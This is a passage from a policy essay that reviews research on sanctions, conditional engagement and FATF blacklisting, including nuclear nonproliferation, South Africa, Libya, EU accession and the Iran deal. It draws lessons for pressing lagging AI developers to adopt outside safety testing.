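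Other factors had effects in a consistent direction but were statistically significant in only about half the regressions. Threats worked better when the sender also offered something, such as aid or a trade concession. This advantage disappeared among imposed sanctions, perhaps because the targets that an offer could win over had already settled. Threats to restrict exports worked less well than other threats, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change a developer's conduct by withholding chips. The reason may only be that senders use export bans against military rivals, who are hard to influence by any method.

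Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats also worked better when the sender stated clearly what had to change. This fits Schelling's warning about open-ended demands, although senders may find it easier to be clear when they are asking for something small.

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argued that the outcome of sanctions depends on how much future conflict the two sides expect. A government that expects more disputes with the sender worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next one and invite further demands. An ally has less reason to fear either. The paradox is that senders are keenest to sanction their rivals, who are the least likely to concede.

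Bapat and colleagues found no systematic effect of either alliance or rivalry on whether sanctions succeed. But Demena and van Bergeijk did find an effect when they pooled 334 estimates from 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018. After correcting for modest to substantial publication bias, which arises when journals prefer striking results, they found that sanctions were more likely to succeed when the two sides had been on good terms, when they had traded heavily beforehand and when the episode was short.

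The findings may differ partly because the studies measured relations differently. Bapat and colleagues recorded only whether the two states were formal allies or long-standing rivals. Many of the pooled studies rated relations on a scale from hostile to cordial, and Demena and van Bergeijk found larger effects with that scale. Most of the pooled estimates on relations also come from Hufbauer's collection. Drezner's argument is plausible and has moderate support, but is not settled.

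The other two pooled results need more caution. The average estimate for trade was slightly negative before any correction, so the conclusion that trade helps depends on the statistical adjustments. The corrected effect of duration is tiny. Episodes also end when the target gives in, so a long episode is partly a sign that the sanctions have failed, and a sender could not make them succeed by setting an early end date.

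### Do senders and targets bargain at all?

Most theories of sanctions assume that the sender and the target watch each other closely and act on what they expect the other to do. Morgan and Kobayashi tested a well-known model of this kind that Morgan developed with Anne Miers in 1999. In the model, a sender has threatened sanctions against a target that is either weak, meaning it would give in if sanctions came, or tough, meaning it would bear them. The sender cannot tell which. A tough target always refuses. A weak one sometimes refuses too, hoping the sender will think it is tough and drop the matter. The sender therefore has to impose sanctions some of the time, or weak targets would always refuse.

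The model accounts for several things that researchers already knew. It implies that threats matter and that imposed sanctions can't succeed more than half the time, even in the best conditions. But it also makes six less obvious predictions, and none of them held up across the various checks. One is that senders should be less likely to impose sanctions that would be very costly to a weak target, because a target that refuses to give in to such a threat is probably tough. In the data, senders were more likely to impose sanctions when they expected the costs to the target to be high. The model also predicts that threats will work better on issues the sender cares about deeply, but they worked worse.

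Morgan and Kobayashi could not observe how much a sender cared about an issue, so they assumed that senders cared most about security issues such as territorial disputes and weapons supplies. This weakens their test, because targets care about those issues too, which could explain why such threats failed.

Morgan and Kobayashi's explanation for the poor fit still deserves attention because it concerns companies. Firms do most of the trade that sanctions interrupt. When governments pass laws telling them to stop, they look for new partners, move into other businesses, evade the law or close. If a sender cancels $3 million of yearly trade, the target pays a mostly one-time cost of adjusting rather than losing $3 million every year. After that it has little to gain by conceding, since reopening the old business would also cost money. Morgan and Kobayashi offer this as a direction for new theory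 and did not test it, but it fits an earlier finding they cite that targets that give in to imposed sanctions usually do so within months.

*Sanctions Effectiveness* summarises an argument by Navin Bapat and Bo Ram Kwon that sanctions work worst when the sender and target trade either very little or a great deal. The sender has little to withhold if trade is low, and its own companies have strong reasons to break the rules if trade is high. At moderate levels of trade, the target tends to concede when threatened, so senders end up imposing sanctions where they are unlikely to work.

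### Deterring nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to advanced AI than tariffs are, because the sender is trying to stop others from developing a dangerous technology. The best-known attempt to measure deterrence by sanctions, Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), studied American policy towards states that might seek the bomb. For years the United States did not punish these states consistently. From the 1970s Congress passed laws that required penalties, and the threat became credible.

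Miller reasoned that a government would now weigh the risk of sanctions before it started a weapons programme. States that depended on the United States for trade, aid or military protection had a lot to lose and would hold back. Only isolated states would go ahead, and sanctions against them would mostly fail. The policy could therefore be working well even if nearly all the sanctions actually imposed failed.

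Miller tested this argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The results fitted it. Since the late 1970s, dependent states had been deterred from starting programmes, and the states that did pursue the bomb were insulated and inward-looking. Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), also counts how often sanctions stopped a programme that had already begun. They did so in three of 22 cases, or 14%, as Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) note in *Roundtable XI-9*, a collection of reviews of the book.

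Two of the exceptions, South Korea and Taiwan, had started their programmes before the new laws existed, so they had not expected sanctions, and both gave way under pressure. The other two, Iraq and, for a time, Iran, backed down after meeting broad international sanctions that were probably harsher than they had expected. In the invented sample above, all four would be among the ten governments that had misjudged the sender.

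The reviewers found the evidence for deterrence convincing but raised several difficulties. Julia Macdonald pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting sales of nuclear technology in the same period, the mid-1970s, so some states may have held back because they could not get the equipment. This effect, called capability denial, is hard to separate from the effect of threats. Matthew Fuhrmann raised a similar question about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Miller's pattern held when he accounted for which states had ratified it.

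The effect of dependence may also be confused with the effect of protection. American troops on a country's soil give it something to lose, but they also protect it, which reduces its need for a bomb. Miller's comparison over time helps separate the two effects, because the United States was already protecting its allies in the 1950s and 1960s. Protection alone would therefore not easily explain why dependence was associated with restraint after the threat of sanctions became credible.

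Andrew Coe thought Miller had neglected the Soviet Union, which also opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. If Coe is right, a state that Washington threatened had a poor alternative to complying, because it could not simply turn to Moscow for help with a bomb. Coe also disputed Miller's view that inducements work less well than sanctions. The main evidence for that view came from France and Pakistan, but Coe observed that both had expected to receive the benefits whether or not they gave up their programmes, so the offers were in effect unconditional. The nuclear record is therefore a poor guide to what a properly conditional offer could achieve.

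Miller later became less confident that the deterrent would last. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he argued that the United States had undermined the assurance that, as Schelling pointed out, every threat needs. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the first Gulf War but remained under heavy sanctions. The United States left its 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions although the evidence showed that Iran was complying. Libya's government fell to a NATO-backed uprising eight years after it gave up its programme. Miller recommended consulting Congress more closely on such deals, providing sanctions relief promptly, and sometimes also lifting sanctions imposed over other disputes.

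### From states to AI developers

Every target in TIES is a state, and companies differ from states in ways that could make sanctions either more or less effective. A company can run out of money or lose its engineers in months, so the same pressure should hurt it sooner. It also has less at stake in most safety demands. Letting an outside laboratory test a model takes time and perhaps exposes some secrets, but it does not threaten a company's existence in the way that Pakistan's leaders may have thought giving up the bomb would threaten theirs. For both reasons, a company would probably concede more often than a state does. But it might also collapse before it reforms, which would remove a laggard without improving anyone's safety practices.

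This reasoning works best when the company lacks its government's support. If the government treats the pressure as an attack on the country, it can replace what the sender has withheld, and the conflict becomes the kind of dispute between rivals that Drezner described. DeepSeek is much more likely than xAI to get such backing against Washington. Beijing may also object to a safety test that it would have accepted from a friendlier source, because agreeing would look like yielding.

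Miller's finding about dependence should also apply to AI, since nothing in it is specific to nuclear weapons. A threat from an American cloud company or government department will matter most to developers that rent its computers or rely on its contracts for income. But the nuclear case had the advantage that both superpowers wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb. An AI developer that loses American models or chips can look for Chinese ones, and the suppliers will often want the business.

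Because AI developers move quickly, a threat is more valuable if it is issued in advance. The average TIES case with a known end lasted about two years and five months, and a developer can release several models in that time. It can also switch to other suppliers, which makes regaining its old access worth less. A rule already in place when the developer makes its choice would avoid some of this delay. For example, a government could announce that any company releasing a frontier model without outside testing will lose its public contracts for a year. Like the American laws of the 1970s, the rule would work best if officials had little freedom to waive it for a favoured company.

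The ability to see what the target is doing is the hardest thing to carry over to AI developers. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller found that states with civil nuclear power had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons, although reactors give them much of the necessary skill and material. He suggested that a secret weapons programme is easier to detect in these states because they buy equipment abroad and usually accept inspections. He also suggested that they have more to lose from sanctions, which could cut off the supplies their power stations need. Other researchers disagree, and have found that states with more peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue weapons.

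Renting computing power to a laggard could work in a similar way. The cloud company would know roughly how much computing the developer was using, and it could close the account. But safety testing leaves far fewer traces than a reactor, which is a large building that inspectors can visit. The company could probably tell that the developer had trained a large model without learning whether anyone had tested it.

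## What has constructive engagement achieved with states?

Throughout the 1980s, Chester Crocker, the American diplomat whose policy made the term "constructive engagement" famous, asked South Africa's white government to move away from apartheid and to give up Namibia, the neighbouring territory it ruled. He proposed a specific exchange for Namibia but set no terms on apartheid. South Africa left Namibia. Apartheid also ended, but only after Congress had rejected Crocker's approach, and mostly for other reasons.

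### South Africa

Crocker set out his argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 1980, shortly before he joined the Reagan administration. According to SMU's *Constructive Engagement and the Sullivan Principles*, President Carter had put more pressure on Pretoria than any earlier president, but apartheid had changed very little. Crocker thought Carter's public criticism and embargo had mainly produced mistrust. He proposed to end punitive trade measures and open a dialogue, so that the United States could act as a friend and guide South Africa away from apartheid.

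The administration delivered much of what it offered. It toned down its criticism, resisted new sanctions, and in 1982 relaxed controls on exports, including some sales to the police and armed forces. It hoped for gradual reform in return, but its policy on apartheid was close to unconditional engagement because the administration did not name the laws that had to be repealed, set a deadline or say what it would take back if nothing happened.

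The South African government did make some reforms in this period, but it is hard to find one that it made because the United States had been friendly. A new constitution in 1983 gave Indian and mixed-race voters their own chambers of parliament, but it gave nothing to the black majority, roughly three-quarters of the population. In 1986 the government abolished the pass laws, which had controlled where black people could live and work. By then the townships had been in revolt for nearly two years, and the police were detaining thousands of people without trial under emergency rule.

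The terms of the exchange over Namibia were much more definite. South Africa would allow elections and independence under a United Nations plan, and Cuba would withdraw its troops from neighboring Angola. The parties signed in December 1988, and Namibia became independent in March 1990. Commonwealth Oral Histories describes Crocker as influential in the negotiations, though he was also lucky. Fighting in southern Angola had become expensive for both sides, and Moscow wanted to spend less on distant wars. Namibia was also a smaller concession, since white South Africans could give it up and still rule at home. The contrast with apartheid therefore suggests that clear terms help, but it doesn't show how much of the result was due to them.

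American companies in South Africa tried an engagement policy of their own. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors, wrote a code that asked them to desegregate their workplaces, pay equally for equal work and train black managers. An outside consultancy graded the companies that signed. Many signatories treated their employees better, but they employed a small share of the workforce and had no power over the law. In 1987 Sullivan concluded that the code had failed to bring down apartheid and called on the companies to leave.

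Constructive engagement had lost its support in Congress by then. Americans were watching South African police beat and shoot protesters on television, and the administration had won no concession from Pretoria. Reagan tried to head off legislation by imposing mild sanctions in 1985. In October 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over his veto, with many Republicans voting to override. The Act banned new investment and imports of coal, steel, textiles and farm products. Unlike Crocker, it also listed what South Africa had to do: free Nelson Mandela and other political prisoners, end the state of emergency, legalise political parties, repeal two of the main apartheid laws, and negotiate with representatives of the black majority. President George H. W. Bush judged that South Africa had met these conditions and lifted the Act's main sanctions in July 1991.

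That sequence makes the Act look more effective than it was. Historians generally give most of the credit to South Africans themselves, including the unions and township movements that made the country ungovernable, the African National Congress, and F. W. de Klerk, the president who decided to negotiate. Economic pressure helped, but some of the most damaging pressure came from private banks, which refused to renew short-term loans in 1985, more than a year before the Act. The collapse of the Soviet bloc then weakened the fear that majority rule would mean a communist state. Most scholars judge Crocker's policy harshly. Its defenders argue that peace in Angola and Namibia made white South Africans feel safer, which made negotiation at home easier. This is plausible, but if so, the credit belongs to the part of the policy that set conditions.

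### Libya gave up its weapons in stages

In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed to dismantle his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and let inspectors watch. The case is useful because the United States had tried three approaches on the same ruler. Jentleson and Whytock compare them in *Who “Won” Libya?*

The Reagan administration wanted Qaddafi out of power and used sanctions and, in 1986, air strikes against Libya. Qaddafi used the foreign threat to rally support, and the strikes may have provoked more terrorism, including the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. In the 1990s Washington sought changes in Libya's policies instead of a change of ruler, and worked through the United Nations, which imposed its own sanctions. Libya became somewhat more restrained but continued its weapons work. The United States offered little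 in return, partly because the families of the Lockerbie victims opposed negotiation. From 1999 American, British and Libyan officials met in secret and began to exchange concessions.

| What Libya did | What it received |
|---|---|
| Handed over two Lockerbie suspects for trial, April 1999 | Suspension of UN sanctions |
| Reached agreement with Britain over a police officer shot from its London mission | Diplomatic relations with Britain |
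| Accepted civil responsibility for Lockerbie and agreed to pay $2.7 billion, 2003 | Permanent end of UN sanctions |
| Opened and began dismantling its weapons programmes, from December 2003 | End of the US travel ban, an American liaison office and the lifting of most US sanctions during 2004 |

Jentleson and Whytock attribute the success to three properties of the strategy. The demands were proportionate to the means, because they required Qaddafi to change his policies but not to give up power. Each side could see that its concessions would be reciprocated. The threatened consequences of refusal were also credible. The talks returned repeatedly to assurances about Qaddafi's hold on power. Before the suspects travelled, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had to pass on a promise that the trial would not be used to "undermine the Libyan regime", and Qaddafi asked for similar assurances in the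 last days before the weapons agreement. Some American officials wanted to add democracy and human rights to the demands, and the British worked to keep one of those officials, John Bolton, off the negotiating team.

Jentleson and Whytock conclude that the Iraq war probably hurried Libya's decision to end its weapons programmes, but that the decision had other causes. Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion, and Libya announced its decision six days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. But Martin Indyk, who led the American side in the early talks, wrote that Libya had already offered in May 1999 to end the programmes.

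Indyk's evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Libya kept buying nuclear technology. It received advanced centrifuges for enriching uranium in 2000, obtained a bomb design in late 2001 or early 2002, and tested centrifuges successfully in 2002. For most of that time the American negotiators were concentrating on Lockerbie and knew little about how far the nuclear programme had advanced. Libya let inspectors in only after the United States and its allies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts in October 2003 and showed the Libyans how much they knew. A target can therefore keep all its promises while doing something dangerous that nobody has asked about.

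Libya needed American technology more than cash. Its oil revenue had risen from under $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year, but American companies had built much of its oil industry and European suppliers could not fully replace them. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff had been searching junkyards for parts to recondition. In terms of the compliance condition, Libya's outside option was poor for what it most wanted, and several years of rising income did not improve it.

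### Joining the European Union

The European Union has probably run the largest programme of conditional engagement. In the 1990s it told the former communist countries of central and eastern Europe that they could join if they became stable democracies and adopted its laws. Ten had joined by 2007. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, analyse this with a model much like the compliance condition, in which the cost of complying is the domestic cost of the reforms. They add that a reward works better when it will come soon and its conditions are clear.

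A club that hardly needs an applicant can credibly threaten to exclude it, but for the same reason the applicant may doubt the club's promise to admit it. A leading AI developer or a rich government has the same problem with a laggard that has little to offer in return.

*Governance by conditionality* (2004), by the same two political scientists, reported comparative case studies across many countries and policy areas, and found that credibility and domestic costs best explained which rules governments adopted. The later paper examines whether this still held after circumstances changed.

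| Setting | Reward or penalty | Credible? | Domestic costs | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central and eastern Europe before joining | Very large | Yes | Mixed | Good |
| The same countries after joining, market rules | Small | Yes | Low | Good |
| The same countries after joining, democratic standards | Large on paper | No, the threat is weak | High | Poor |
| Western Balkans and Turkey before joining | Very large | No, the promise is weak | High | Poor |

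Turkey's reforms faltered as its prospects of joining the EU became doubtful. It had reformed quickly after the EU named it a candidate in 1999, helped by a new governing party that had its own reasons to weaken the old state. Formal negotiations began in 2005. But between 55% and 59% of people in EU surveys from 2005 to 2010 opposed Turkish membership, whether or not Turkey met the conditions, and France and Austria said they would hold referendums. Vetoes, mostly by Cyprus and France, froze about half the negotiating chapters. Turkish reform slowed and then reversed. Macedonia had also reformed eagerly until Greece blocked its membership talks over the country's name. Macedonia changed its name in 2019 to settle the dispute, but first France and then Bulgaria blocked it for other reasons.

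Compliance was also harder for these governments than for the earlier applicants, since many were poorer, had weaker administrations and had recently been through wars, so it is difficult to blame everything on credibility. The best evidence that credibility also mattered is that two governments made concessions that were very unpopular at home when the EU offered something specific and near. Croatia cooperated in the search for a general wanted for war crimes when the start of its membership talks depended on it. Serbia entered talks with Kosovo, whose independence it does not recognise, when the EU made clear that refusing would block its path to membership, and the European Commission promptly recommended Serbia for candidate status.

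Membership can be granted only once, which limits its use as an incentive. The governments of Hungary, from 2010, and Poland, from 2015, concentrated power in their own hands and weakened the courts. The EU could suspend a member's rights only if every other member agreed that a serious breach had occurred, so the two governments could protect each other. The EU later acquired a sanction that a majority could impose, and in December 2022 it suspended about €6.3 billion in funds for Hungary. Hungary passed some judicial reforms the following year, and the Commission released about €10 billion that it had frozen under separate rules, but the wider complaints remained.

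Compliance with ordinary market rules went better than Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had predicted. From 2008 to 2015, most of the new members broke EU law less often than most of the old ones, with Poland the main exception. Countries that had set up specialised offices to apply EU law before they joined complied better afterwards. The practices a reward encourages can therefore last after the reward has been given, at least where they are not burdensome and somebody has a permanent job maintaining them. A safety team that a developer hired to qualify for access might similarly survive, though a chief executive can close a department more easily than a state can.

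The EU's record may also make offers look more effective than they are. Many people in central and eastern Europe wanted democracy and markets regardless of what the EU offered, and some governments used its conditions as an excuse for reforms they already favoured. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier are also reviewing the evidence for their own theory. But public enthusiasm alone doesn't easily explain their finding that reforms slowed when membership became doubtful, since majorities in the Western Balkans still wanted to join.

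### Iran and the sender's side of the bargain

The nuclear agreement that Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU required Iran to act first. Iran took about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of use, shipped almost all its enriched uranium abroad and disabled the core of an unfinished reactor. The other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions only after the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed these steps in January 2016. For fifteen years, Iran was to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and to enrich it no further than 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations, whereas a bomb normally needs about 90%. Inspectors watched the main sites continuously.

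The deal's most inventive provision, called snapback, dealt with cheating. UN sanctions are normally hard to impose because any permanent member of the Security Council can veto them. Under snapback, if a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Britain, for example, could bring the sanctions back even if Russia objected.

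The snapback provision, which allowed sanctions to be restored, was meant to keep the chance that Iran could cheat and still keep its sanctions relief (q0) low. The agreement had no comparable provision to keep the chance of relief if Iran complied (q1) high. If a country that had lifted sanctions left the agreement, Iran's only real remedy was to break the limits on its own nuclear program.

President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping within its main limits. He objected that the limits would expire, that they did not cover missiles, and that sanctions relief gave Iran money to spend on armed groups abroad. These were weaknesses in the deal, but none was a breach of it. The European governments stayed in the deal, but their companies mostly left Iran because the United States threatened to punish foreign firms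 that traded there.

Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then exceeded them in steps it announced beforehand, which looks more like bargaining than a rush to build a weapon. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%. By June 2025 it held more than 400 kilograms at that level, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

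Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025. They offered to postpone it for up to six months if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The two sides did not agree, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. The procedure had worked as designed, but by then Iran had been under American sanctions for seven years and had comparatively little left to lose. The policy debate has since focused more on force than on bargaining over sanctions. The Atlantic Council's *Three lessons from Libya for the war in Iran* is about how outside powers should set the political goals and limits of a military intervention.

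The deal worked as intended between 2016 and 2018, and the inspectors' reports make this one of the better-documented successes of conditional engagement. Nobody can know whether it would have lasted until the limits expired. Its collapse shows that even a very good system for detecting the target's violations is not enough if the sender can leave without consequences for itself.

### When engagement builds the dangerous capability

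The United States and other suppliers shared civilian nuclear technology partly in the hope that recipients would accept inspections and forgo weapons. In the 1960s, for example, the United States helped Iran with its first research reactor under the Atoms for Peace programme. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested the effects of such assistance using a new dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. The pattern held even for help that suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor.

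India is the best-known example. In the 1950s, Canada supplied it with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, which it described as a peaceful explosion.

The statistics are less conclusive than the example, because governments did not hand out agreements at random. A state already considering a bomb has good reason to sign as many as it can, and the help it sought would then appear to have tempted it. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is a published reply to Fuhrmann's argument. Matthew Kroenig's own research linked the spread of weapons more narrowly to "sensitive" assistance, which means help with making bomb material or designing a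 weapon. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can safely share reactors as long as they withhold a few technologies, but Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

Miller, by contrast, found that nuclear energy programmes had rarely led to weapons. More than 15 countries have sought nuclear weapons since the first power reactor opened in 1954, but only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) began seeking them after starting a nuclear energy programme.

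Both results could be correct, because Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which led only to some training or a small research reactor. Miller counted countries that were operating or building nuclear power plants. A country with a few trained physicists and a research reactor has some of the skills, but it is harder to monitor than one with power plants and has much less to lose. If this explains the difference, engagement is riskiest when it gives the target a lasting capability without keeping it dependent on the provider.

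The United States has tried to share civilian nuclear technology without spreading the ability to build weapons. In a 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates and a later one with Taiwan, it offered cooperation on condition that the other side give up making its own nuclear fuel, the step that brings a country closest to a bomb. Supporters called this the "Gold Standard". The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center noted that American officials seemed reluctant to adopt the phrase, and that one complained it made their other agreements look inadequate. Miller also cites studies finding that countries competing to sell reactors lowered their export standards.

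AI has no equivalent of the Gold Standard yet, because the chips used for safety tests can also train stronger models. An outside evaluation adds less to a developer's capabilities than a shipment of chips, though the developer can still use the results to improve its product. Rented computing power falls between the two, because it helps the developer build models but keeps the developer dependent on the supplier.

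### Why some offers worked

*Honey and Vinegar* (2000), a collection of case studies edited by Haass and O'Sullivan, includes American attempts to engage Iraq and Vietnam. Between 1988 and 1990 the United States gave Iraq about a billion dollars a year in credit guarantees for food purchases, hoping to moderate Saddam Hussein after his war with Iran. The credits continued even though he had recently used poison gas on Iraqi Kurds, so he had no reason to think that they depended on his conduct. In August 1990 he invaded Kuwait. In 1991 the Bush administration gave Vietnam a written road map in four stages, each matching steps towards normal relations with Vietnamese help in settling the war in Cambodia and accounting for missing American servicemen. The United States lifted its embargo in 1994 and restored diplomatic relations in 1995. Vietnam had lost its Soviet aid and badly wanted trade,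 so it would have been receptive to many kinds of offer. Still, Haass and O'Sullivan had good grounds for preferring explicit road maps, with penalties for a target that takes the benefits and does nothing.

But explicit terms did not save the Iran deal or keep Turkey reforming. Success may have depended more on how much the demand threatened the people who had to accept it. Qaddafi could give up his centrifuges and remain in power, and Vietnam's leaders could cooperate over Cambodia and do the same. Ending apartheid, or restoring independent courts in Hungary, would have weakened or ended the government's hold on power. Offers mostly worked when the demand left that hold intact and failed when it did not. Most demands on AI laggards are of the less threatening kind, since a company can submit to outside testing and publish the results without ceasing to compete. A demand that it stop building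 advanced models would threaten the company more directly, and an offer of chips or contracts is unlikely to persuade it to agree.

The sender's reliability is harder to arrange, as Turkey and Iran both discovered. Companies have an advantage over states here because a court can hold them to a contract, whereas no court could make the United States honour the Iran deal after an election. A laggard that doubts a cloud provider's word could ask for a five-year contract that promises it computing power for as long as it passes specified tests. But the government could still order the provider to stop, as Washington did when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5.

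Haass and O'Sullivan also distinguished between engaging a government and engaging its society. They wanted firm conditions for the government, but thought contact with businesses, universities and civic groups could often be unconditional. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to invite a lagging developer's researchers to safety workshops and share testing methods with them, while withholding chips from the developer until its practices improve. Fuhrmann's finding about trained scientists is a reason to choose carefully what those workshops teach.

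## Does exclusion work better when the terms of return are published?

Governments run several schemes that penalise laggards and publish what each must do to end the penalty. The best studied is an international list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Listed countries passed the required laws much faster than others did, although many have barely enforced them. Regulators who blocked AI chatbots on similar terms also got changes within weeks, but these were mostly to privacy notices and image filters and hardly affected how companies train and test their models.

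### How countries get on and off the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards for stopping money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, though more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its 40 recommendations. It cannot fine a country or order a bank to do anything, but it names jurisdictions that fall short. Most of these go on the grey list, which is for countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses. A separate blacklist covers Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

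The process usually starts with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other governments review a country's laws and visit it. They grade its rules against each recommendation, and how well the system works in practice against 11 outcomes. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country fails if, for example, it gets one of the two lowest grades on at least 20 recommendations, or the lowest grade on at least six outcomes.

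The country then has a year to improve before FATF names it. If it makes too little progress, FATF draws up an action plan, and the government commits to finishing it by agreed dates. FATF publishes the unfinished items beside the country's name and updates its lists three times a year. Once the country has completed the plan, a team visits to check whether the reforms are in place and likely to last (*How the FATF lists and de-lists countries*, 2025). If they are, FATF removes the country from its lists.

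Monaco spent 28 months on FATF's grey list. FATF listed it in June 2024 and later found that it had substantially completed its plan, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). FATF removed Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 30 October 2026. At the same meeting, FATF kept Vietnam on the list and warned the country about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

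By October 2024, FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly named 112 of them. Of those 112, 85 (76%) had made the required reforms and left the process, according to SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. In economic sanctions cases, the target makes at least a partial concession about a third of the time, but the two rates are not really comparable because FATF both writes the plans and decides whether countries have completed them. A private warning also seems to be seldom enough, since about four in five of the jurisdictions reviewed ended up on a public list.

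### What listing did to national laws

The number of countries with strong laws against financing terrorism rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 in 2015. The political scientist Julia Morse gives much of the credit to the list, which FATF began publishing in its present form in February 2010. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) tests this with survival analysis, which estimates how likely a country without a law is to adopt one in each period and how much listing changes that chance. The study's appendices include *Countries Included in Survival Analysis* (2020), a comparison of matched countries, and a placebo test, which checks whether a method finds effects where none should exist.

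In a later talk, Morse reported that almost all listed countries had adopted a strong law within 60 months, compared with about 25% of unlisted ones. Listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. In 2009, none of the countries FATF later listed had a strong law, while about 20% of those it never listed did. Germany and Brazil, both unlisted, were slower to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

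FATF chooses countries because their controls are poor, and one would normally expect such countries to reform more slowly than others, which makes Morse's result harder to dismiss. However, FATF gives priority to countries with at least $5 billion in financial assets, and these may have had more reason to respond. Listing also brings detailed instructions, a deadline, regular reviews and bad publicity, and Morse's study measures their combined effect. No study appears to have compared a list that publishes its terms with a similar one that does not, so it is unclear how much the terms themselves contributed.

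Morse attributes the list's effect to banks, which enforce it of their own accord. Regulators can fine a bank heavily for failing to screen its customers, and such fines came to almost $2 billion in 2021. A listing is a simple sign that customers from that country need more checks. Payments become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks leave. Local banks then press their government to pass the laws. Countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest.

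The evidence that banks pull back is weaker than the evidence about laws. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, reran Morse's analysis of money that foreigners hold in or lend to a country's banks. They found that gaps in the data had reduced the sample from 47 listed countries to 10. When they restored all 47, which required dropping the control variables, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Their test is crude without those controls, though dropping them had made little difference in the smaller sample.

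More recent work does find a cost. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) used quarterly data and the exact dates of FATF's announcements, and found that grey-listing reduced inflows of bank money and capital by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, mainly in emerging and developing economies. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) compared listed countries with weighted averages of similar ones and found that listing had lowered income per person in a third of the listed countries. So listing seems to hurt only some countries. Governments may also reform because they fear a loss that would not have happened.

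Lagarda and Verastegui also found that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list. In the compliance condition, this lowers q1, the chance of having access after doing everything the sender asked. FATF did not order banks to leave the country and cannot order them to return, and a bank that has closed its accounts there must pay to rebuild the relationship. A sender that relies on others to enforce an exclusion therefore cannot promise that meeting its published terms will restore access.

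Published terms have achieved least with Iran and North Korea. *Julia C. Morse's "The Bankers' Blacklist"* (2022), a short piece by Morse on her book, notes that sanctions had already cut both countries off from most of global finance, so being on the list did them little further harm. Iran did pass some of the required laws after FATF suspended its call for countermeasures in 2016. Opponents argued that the remaining reforms would bring no relief while American sanctions continued, and FATF restored the call in full in 2020.

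Syria and Yemen both carried out significant reforms, but they stayed on the list because FATF could not safely send inspectors to check the reforms.

### Laws that nobody enforces

A law against financing terrorism does little if prosecutors never use it. In a 2015 survey, FATF found that only 33 jurisdictions, or 17% of those it asked, had convicted anyone of the offence. The figure somewhat overstates the failure, because some countries have few terrorists to prosecute and others convict them of different crimes. But more than 100 countries had strong laws by then, so most of them had apparently never convicted anyone under those laws.

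Countries can also adjust the numbers assessors look at. FATF treats reports of suspicious transactions as evidence that banks are helping to expose money laundering, but countries have no common definition of a report. *Strategies to avoid blacklisting* (Ferwerda, Deleanu and Unger, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show how this lets a country avoid the blacklist. A government could count minor alerts as full reports, which would make its banks look more vigilant without exposing any more money laundering.

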